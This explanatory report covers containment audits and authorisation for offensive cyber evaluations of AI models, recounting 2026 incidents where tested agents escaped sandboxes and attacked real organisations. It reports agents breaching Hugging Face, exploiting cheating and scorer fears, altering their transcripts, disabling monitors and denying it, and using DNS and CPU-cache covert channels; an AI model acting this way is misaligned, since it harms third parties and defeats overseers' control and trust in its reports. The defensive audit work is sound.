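# Independent containment audits and special authorisation for unrestricted cyber evaluations of AI models

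## What is an unrestricted cyber evaluation, and what would an audit or an authorisation add?

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and such frameworks set capability thresholds beyond which a developer needs further assessments or stronger safeguards. To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators have to let it attack a target.

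Developers test their own models, often before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. They also use commercial evaluators. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, the evaluator Irregular lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the users of its test suite. Governments also test models, chiefly through the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which examines frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its American counterpart is CAISSI (formerly CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The two institutes assessed the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3 together in 2026, and UK AISI published the assessment.

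In 2026, several such tests reached real systems and real people. One possible precaution is a containment audit, in which an outsider examines the test environment beforehand. Containment means all the measures that keep a model's actions and their effects inside the intended environment. Another possible precaution is special authorisation, in which someone with the power to refuse must approve each of the most dangerous tests.

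### From prompt to score

A language model on its own only produces text. Evaluators connect it to software called scaffolding, which runs the commands the model writes and returns the output so the model can write the next command. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, from which the model attacks its target.

The model does not have to run inside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in. AISI classifies a sandbox's isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use, and whether it may execute code), host (whether it can break out onto the underlying machine) and network (which outside systems it can contact). Isolation can be strong on one axis and weak on another. In the AISI test that went wrong in July 2026, virtual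 machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems and no agent tried to break out, but the internet connection was open.

The simpler form of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, which comes from hacking competitions. The model has to break into something and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Irregular gives the model a goal, details of the environment and instructions for using tools such as a command line, then allows it a limited number of interactions. The flag is impossible to guess and usually consists of random hexadecimal characters.

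In an invented example, a model is prompted to read a protected file on a web server at a given internal address. It has a command line on a neighbouring machine and a hundred turns. The model scans the server, finds a login form and enters text that the server's database runs as a command. This returns a list of accounts, and the model logs in as the administrator and opens the file. A script detects the flag in the output, and the run counts as a success. If the model succeeds in seven runs out of ten, its success rate is 70%.

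The method is attractive because nobody has to judge the quality of the answer, but the score ignores how the model found the flag. Under Irregular's rule, a run succeeds when the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text. A model that stumbles on the flag in a file the testers forgot to protect scores as well as one that breaks in the intended way, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reached the flag through an outsider's computer would also get the same score. The Frontier Model Forum lists other weaknesses: models may have seen published solutions in training, and developers use such different scaffolding that their results are hard to compare.

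A cyber range is larger than a CTF. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, which experts arrange into attack chains that start from an initial foothold in the network. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Ranges test whether a model can sustain a long operation, which CTFs mostly don't, but they have usually lacked active defenders.

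Some tests use real products as targets. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has the model attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. This differs from a live test, in which the model can reach real systems outside the test environment, but it creates its own containment problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how OpenAI's model found previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) in a widely deployed database system and in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Even if no packet leaves the sandbox, the test log then contains a working attack on software that other people are running. Irregular left out the technical details and is disclosing the flaws to the parties concerned.

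### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

People who call a cyber evaluation unrestricted may mean that the safeguards are off, that the model has internet access, or that nobody has set a firm limit on the targets. A test can have any one of these without the others.

The safeguard usually at issue is the cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous cyber activity by a model. Testers switch it off because a blocked attack doesn't show what the model could have done without the filter, and filters fail. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its defences, and it worked against the best-defended systems. Most of the results below come from tests without classifiers. Switching off the classifier also removes a filter that might have stopped an attack on the wrong computer.

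UK AISI allowed internet access in some range tests so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff will now have to justify such access, which used to be a default.

Limits on targets are part of the rules of engagement, the written terms that set what a model may attack, what it must leave alone and when the test stops. These limits can still leave gaps. According to a 4 August post about outside tests of OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026), the prompt in UK AISI's July evaluation identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

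That July evaluation therefore ran with classifiers off, internet access and incomplete limits on targets. A CTF evaluation that Irregular ran the same month also used reduced safeguards, but Irregular meant it to be offline and told the models that it was. A configuration mistake connected it to the internet anyway, and a fictional target had the same name as a real domain. UK AISI's latest range test had safeguards off and no internet access, and gave the agents only an objective. A loosely worded objective is much less risky when there is no outside connection. Because "unrestricted" doesn't specify the safeguards, internet access or limits on targets, anyone who has to approve a test needs to know all three.

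### What the models can now do

Containment mattered less when models were bad at cyber tasks. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By mid-May, Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

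AISI acknowledged that the April result showed the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. A model's score also depends on how many tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) it is allowed to use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two ranges, found that raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

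Developers set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cyber, according to the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 summary. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, with tools and without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, has the same rating.

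Irregular's measurements are somewhat at odds with that label. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the challenges rated Hard, the success rate rose from 17% to 39%. But neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class, and Irregular concluded that the capabilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That conclusion depends heavily on what "hardened" means, and the Forum notes that there is limited consensus on security best practice.

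UK AISI's newest range is a simulated company designed to be harder to break into, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI describes it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. AISI spent five months on the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and expected no public model to complete it in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

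AISI calls these findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right for budgets and scaffolding, but other features of the test made it easier than a real intrusion. No human defenders were watching, a Windows feature that protects credentials was off, and the network had no real users or cloud services.

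The range also had an error in a router's settings, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review had missed the error. Nothing suggests that it opened a way out of the range, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's statement that every run had the internet off. Still, a competent team had built a network that behaved differently from its design, and found out only after the models had used the difference. A sandbox is also a network that people configure, so it could contain similar errors. Models this good at finding unplanned routes through a network will probably be good at finding unplanned routes out of one. That is an inference, which Zero Energy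 did not test, but it is a reasonable assumption for planning.

### Evaluating, auditing, certifying, authorising

Suppose a testing institute wanted to run a range like Zero Energy with an internet connection. This could involve four different acts, which are easy to confuse.

The evaluation tests the models by running them on the cyber range and counting the tasks they solve. In a containment audit, someone who does not run the test environment checks it against stated criteria, such as whether outgoing traffic can reach only the permitted services or whether staff can stop a run in time. Certification is a formal statement by an auditing body that the environment meets a stated standard, so it requires both a standard and a body that other people have reason to trust. Authorisation is a recorded decision by a person or committee on whether a particular test may start, with a given model,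 certain safeguards off and certain connections open.

For Zero Energy, the NCSC reviewed the security architecture of the simulated company, which affects how hard the target is to break into. Whether a model's actions could leave UK AISI's own systems is a separate question, so a favourable review of the target's defences would not show that the model was contained.

An audit adds a second check for differences between the environment testers believe they have and the one they actually have. Irregular's evaluation had such a difference, because it was designed to run offline but was actually online. UK AISI's open connection in July did not, because the institute had put it there on purpose. An auditor who only compared the settings with the plan would have found that they matched. The plan itself needed review. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk with earlier generations of models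 and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Requiring authorisation for each high-risk test would force somebody to revisit it, but would not guarantee a better decision.

Some forms of approval already exist. UK AISI's sandboxing guidance, from August 2025, provides for senior responsible owners and technical leads to decide case by case. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk outside evaluations and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. UK AISI also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, independently review the July incident. None of these arrangements is a certificate or a public licence. The organisation that wants to run a test and the developer that supplies the model still decide whether to start it.

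## What went wrong in the 2026 tests, and which failures could an audit have caught?

The 2026 incidents had three different causes, though from outside they all look like a model attacking somebody real instead of its practice target. At OpenAI, agents broke through a barrier meant to keep them off the internet. At Irregular, staff believed there was a barrier when there wasn't one. At UK AISI, the testers opened the connection themselves and gave the agents no rules for using it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also found three separate failures behind these disclosures, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, and warned that anyone who conflates them may fix the wrong thing.

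An auditor could make the same mistake. A configuration check compares the environment with its description, an adversarial test has someone try to get out of it, and a review of the terms assesses whether the plan is acceptable. Each would have caught some of these incidents and missed others.

### OpenAI's agents break through

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models have to build working attacks on flaws in given programs. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with cyber classifiers off. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents' containers had no direct route to the internet. However, the agents fetched software packages from an internal server that ran a product called Artifactory and could reach the internet.

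On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package server and got onto the internet. They found exposed login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into the company. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

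OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way out one day later.

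The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

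Many of these agents had tasks with no legitimate solution, because an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they wrongly expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that OpenAI's first disclosure had instead described the agents as reaching an answer key. If the investigators are right, moving the answers somewhere safer would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

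OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could redact anything non-public, although the investigators took no payment and report that no undisclosed redaction mattered to their conclusions. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they concede that it could have misled them. The scope is a bigger problem for anyone interested in audits, because it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. The public's information about the barrier and the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings.

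A configuration check would probably have passed the environment, because the containers had no direct connection, as intended, and OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one agent's first attempt to get out. A check of software versions would have helped against a related attack on 19 July, when agents used an already published Linux flaw to break out into OpenAI's infrastructure. It would not have found the unknown flaws in the package server.

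An adversarial test had a much better chance of catching this failure. The agents escaped within about a day of the restart, so an auditor who had given the same models the same package server, with nothing real behind it, would probably have seen them get through within days. A competent reviewer could also have objected to the design without finding a flaw, because compromising a single product was enough to defeat the isolation. Every agent could reach the package server, many workloads shared one set of credentials for it, and it connected to the internet.

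The easiest test might have been to ask for the incident log. By 6 July it would have shown an administrator-level compromise by the agents that the environment was supposed to contain.

An audit could still have missed all this. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed, so a test with an earlier model could have understated what the research model would do. A test with a single agent would have missed the collaboration, which produced results that the investigators doubt even a long-running agent could have achieved alone. An auditor who visited in April would have been too early to find any record of trouble.

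### An offline test that was online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic found three incidents by the following day and published them on 30 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests in Irregular's environments. As in Irregular's test of OpenAI's models, safeguards were reduced and the prompts wrongly described the simulation as offline.

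In one of these tests, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it, extracting credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Anthropic added in a September follow-up that the model had also deleted records.

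In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the last of the three, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

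In a fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic's first review missed it, and the company came across the transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR.

Accounts differ on how many separate failures there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and treats all the later disclosures as the same underlying problem, but Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents used a different scenario. Only the Opus 4.7 case fits the matching-name explanation. There were most likely two faults: an unintended internet connection that affected several scenarios and an unlucky name in one of them. On that reading, all four of Anthropic's cases involved the connection, and the Opus 4.7 case also involved the name.

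OpenAI's case closely matches the name story. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had mistaken a real website for the practice target and exploited it. OpenAI added that the model also found and used credentials for the site. Meta's case seems to fit too. Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator had put its model Muse Spark 1.1 online and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. ComplexDiscovery reports that an Irregular spokesperson attributed this to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The news site The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal environment, which Meta had not confirmed at that point.

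It is harder to tell whether Google's Gemini cases involved the scenario. Irregular's account does not name its customers or describe any Gemini run, and its statement about later disclosures can only cover those already public when the company wrote it.

An audit was most likely to catch this group, whatever the exact count. A simple check before each run would show whether a machine that is supposed to be offline can reach an outside address. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends a similar approach of listing the tools, credentials and paths out of the environment, then testing those paths before the run starts. This has a big advantage over watching what the models do, because the open connection was there from the start, whereas models attacked outsiders in only a tiny fraction of runs, often hundreds of turns in.

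Checking the name is less reliable. Irregular normally looks for existing companies and websites before inventing a name, but it missed this domain because the site was obscure. Even if a name is unused when checked, someone may register it later. The clash would have done no harm if the connection had been closed.

An audit could still have failed here if it had relied on documents. Anthropic's prompts described an offline test, and Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. An auditor who visited only Anthropic would have read a consistent description of an environment that Irregular was running. A single visit to Irregular might not have been enough either, because the firm runs thousands of simulations with varying settings, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The list of environments to inspect could also have been incomplete. Anthropic's first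 review covered the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed a set of connected runs.

An auditor should put very little trust in a model to notice that a test has reached the real internet and stop. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away good evidence that the internet was real, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs of reality, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time. Anthropic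 still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which seems right.

### Open internet and no rules for using it

UK AISI's incident began on 25 July, when the institute started comparing seven models on an old cyber range and a new one. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the outside world in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

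In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used those messages. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

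Neither a configuration check nor an attempt to break the sandbox would have flagged a connection that was open by design. AISI was not careless about configuration in general. On 7 July, it had published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

A review of the test's terms should have caught the missing rules on internet use, among other problems. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time with purpose-built tools. The agents needed the internet to download tools, but they were given much broader access than that required. A reviewer could have asked why the connection wasn't limited to that purpose.

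AISI describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in frontier evaluations, and says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions about such things. An auditor from the same small field, applying the standards of June 2026, might well have agreed and not raised the issue. By 25 July there was less excuse, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days earlier and Anthropic had stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Anyone approving that particular test that week would have had to take into account both events, which happened too late to affect an approval given in the spring.

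Adding a rule to the prompt would also have been a weak remedy on its own, because it would have left the connection unchanged. ExploitGym's instructions were clear that only one intended flaw counted, and hundreds of agents still went to great lengths to get around them.

Even narrow permissions can go wrong, as a milder case shows. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on benchmark software from UK AISI. The sandbox blocked most of the web but had an allowlist of outside services the model could contact to maintain software packages. The list included GitHub, where the benchmark's answers were public, and the model fetched them. ComplexDiscovery doesn't count this as an escape, and nobody outside was harmed. The configuration may have matched the allowlist, so to catch the problem, an auditor would have had to check what else the model could get from each permitted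 service.

### Tasks that could not be solved as intended

The three causes concern how the agents could get out. In each group, some agents also looked for a way out after the intended route had failed. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible. Opus 4.7 struggled to reach its simulated target before it turned to the real company, and Anthropic's research model started scanning the internet when it couldn't reach its target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope.

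An auditor could check fairly easily whether each task is solvable by having somebody solve it in the intended way from inside the environment, with exactly the access the model will have. That would have removed one reason for models to search for a way out, without any change to the network. It would not have been sufficient, because AISI reports that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Some useful benchmarks may also contain impossible tasks by accident, because nobody yet knows which flaws are exploitable. Where a task may have no solution, the auditor should judge the barrier on the assumption that the model will test every boundary.

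### How rare the incidents were, and how long they went unnoticed

Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. UK AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or roughly one in 12. These rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's total covers runs in which the company thought the model could have obtained internet access, whether or not the model had a connection or any reason to look for one. AISI's agents all had an open connection and a hard task. The low rates therefore can't be used to predict what a capable model will do when it has an open connection.

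The delay before the testers noticed also varied enormously.

| Case | First known outside activity | Testers noticed | Delay | What alerted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Unusual outgoing traffic |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | Alert on OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | About 3 months | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
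| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |

AISI staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected an agent using Tor, an anonymity network. An agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have remained active for longer.

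Nobody noticed the failures in Irregular's environments at the time. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything either. Irregular explains that cyber test logs are full of attacks by design, so standard monitoring tools also flag the legitimate ones. Each discovery depended on the one before. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review, Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about its models.

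An auditor who relied on reading transcripts afterwards to make up for weak barriers could still miss incidents. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then examined more closely, finding the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. But when Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, it found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

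Agents can also falsify transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the record of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These changes were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a system that has breached a boundary cannot be relied on for evidence that the boundary held, and they want testers to monitor the boundary separately. Network records kept outside the environment are better evidence, provided that the agents can't reach the monitoring system. Agents at OpenAI came close to reaching the company's monitoring system. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 secrets stored on internal systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

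## What would an auditor inspect, and against which standard?

A large part of a containment audit would consist of rewriting vague claims as specific ones that an auditor can test. For example, "Our sandbox is secure" could become "A program with administrator rights on this machine cannot reach any outside address", which an auditor can test by logging in to the machine and trying to reach one.

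UK AISI and OpenAI have both described their rebuilt environments in enough detail to suggest what an auditor might inspect. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests and their environments, with support from the NCSC. It now blocks outgoing traffic (egress) at two levels, supplies resources locally and runs automatic pre-flight checks to confirm before each run that the required controls are working. With this first phase complete, AISI could resume most of its evaluations.

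OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a research environment in which sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the offline policy covers frontier training and most evaluations, so an auditor would want a list of the evaluations it doesn't cover. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators have not verified all of OpenAI's fixes. Because OpenAI is describing its own work, an auditor would treat its description as a set of claims to test.

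Two sets of government guidance cover similar topics. On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during training and evaluation. The news site The Vanguard USA summarises them. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November. It focuses on higher-risk tests, in which agents can run code or access credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards.

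### Isolation of the computer

Code that the model runs should not be able to take control of the host machine. How confident an auditor can be of this depends on the type of sandbox. The Stack, a technology news site, explains that ordinary containers share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), so an attack on the kernel could escape the container. The tool gVisor intercepts many of a container's requests before they reach the host's kernel, but an attacker might break gVisor first and then the host. OpenAI chose microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that each have their own kernel, which the hardware helps keep separate from the host's.

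The auditor would need a list of every sandbox in use, with its type and software version. The list should come from the running systems, because a design document won't show old containers that were mistakenly left in use.

To test the isolation, the auditor would have a capable model try to break out. AISI has published an open-source benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench, which runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine so that a model that escapes the container is still isolated from real infrastructure. An auditor could use the same setup but should put the tester's own configuration in the container, because a good result with AISI's containers is weak evidence about anyone else's.

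If the tester already relies on virtual machines, the outer barrier has to be a different kind of barrier, such as a separate computer with no outside connection. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents found ways out of virtual machines when the company set them to attack its infrastructure.

### Network paths and the allowlist

An auditor would need to test more than whether a web page opens from inside the sandbox, as an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows. A research model in an environment without internet access had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and the network blocked its direct requests to search engines. But the environment's DNS resolver, which translates domain names into network addresses, still forwarded lookups to the outside.

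Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* explains that the model hid questions inside domain names and got answers back from a public chatbot. In one of these questions, the model asked for the capital of France, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports.

If a pre-flight check had only tried to open a web page, this environment would have appeared offline. A better check also looks up a domain name whose server the auditor controls, so the auditor can see whether the lookup arrives. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and restricted DNS lookups to approved domains and record types.

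AISI also blocks outgoing traffic at two levels. The second block adds much less if both can fail for the same reason, such as when one administrator account or configuration file controls both. An auditor could make a copy of the environment that isn't connected to any real systems, switch off each block in turn, and repeat all the tests against the remaining one.

Every service on an allowlist is another path out of the test environment. The software company GitLab (2026) points out that most allowlists were written to stop data from leaving and now have to stop other things too. For each entry, the auditor should ask why the test needs the service, whether an agent could store or publish anything there, and whether the service will contact other systems when an agent asks it to. A package server that fetches new software from the internet on request is a path to the internet even if it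 has no known flaw.

Hosting resources locally shortens the allowlist, which is probably the most useful part of AISI's redesign. Agents cannot exploit the route by which software enters the sandbox if staff copy it in from a separate system that the sandbox cannot contact. But if the server inside the environment fetches its own updates, this recreates the arrangement that OpenAI's agents exploited in July.

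OpenAI has made one claim that is unusually easy to test. In August, SecurityWeek reported that the company had reconfigured its network boundaries so that compromising a single workload (one computing job) could not on its own give access to the internet or to internal networks. An auditor could take full control of one workload and see what else can be reached from it. The auditor would also have to ask whether shared services, such as the package server that failed in July, count as workloads.

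### Credentials and separation between runs

A sandbox with good network blocks may still contain a password that works elsewhere, and the password becomes useful as soon as a block fails. Under the Australian guidance, testers should limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. The claim to audit would be that every credential in the sandbox works only for the task and only until the run ends. The evidence would be an inventory of credentials with their permissions and expiry dates. To test the claim, the auditor would search the sandbox for anything that looks like a credential, try each one against systems outside the task, then revoke a few and measure how long they keep working.

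An agent is likely to search more thoroughly than a person with a checklist. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI staff put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox and prompted it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the DNS settings. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research.

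AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a proxy (a relay for network requests) to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it and connected directly to outside services. An auditor who signed off after the first round of fixes would have missed the later workarounds.

The agents in one run should also be unable to pass anything to the agents in another. An auditor would inspect a list of everything that runs share, including storage, package servers and physical machines. The auditor could also leave a harmless marker in one run and have an agent in another look for it. The American agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which removes many of the places where an agent could leave something for another run.

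Some communication channels are harder to remove. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* describes a test in which OpenAI asked agents on separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network connection. The agents did so using small differences in how long the processor took to load data. OpenAI then added checks for this kind of communication to its monitoring. Running separate tests on separate physical machines would close this channel but cost more. A writable package server is still more urgent to look for, because agents used one in July to coordinate an actual attack.

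### Monitoring

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. An auditor can't determine those limits in general, but can measure how one monitor performs in one environment if the tester commits to a numerical target, such as alerting a named person within 15 minutes of any unauthorised connection.

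OpenAI's monitor has several stages, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a human should step in. When OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

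That is encouraging, but a replay is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI's engineers knew about the July attack when they expanded the monitoring, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to the monitor. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The monitor flagged that breach within 15 minutes, and a person started to review the alert three minutes later.

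An auditor could add surprise drills, in which a harmless program makes a forbidden connection during a normal test. The drills should include slow and ordinary-looking traffic, since the alert that exposed AISI's July incident depended on an agent's use of Tor. They should also run during the attacks that a cyber test is meant to produce. Standard tools flag those attacks too, so the auditor would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because staff who receive hundreds of false alarms a day will eventually stop reading the alerts.

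Agents may also interfere with the monitor. Clubic reports that in early October, during internal programming work at OpenAI, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent disabled alerts to the security team, and a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitoring module and then denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission. Whatever the reason, the auditor should try to disable the monitor from every position an agent could reach. The American agencies ask operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, so the auditor could also turn the monitor off and check whether the run stops.

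The same agencies suggest canaries, decoys that only an agent outside its intended bounds would touch. They are easy to set up, and an auditor can test one in minutes by touching it, but they help only if the agent happens to come across them.

### The emergency stop

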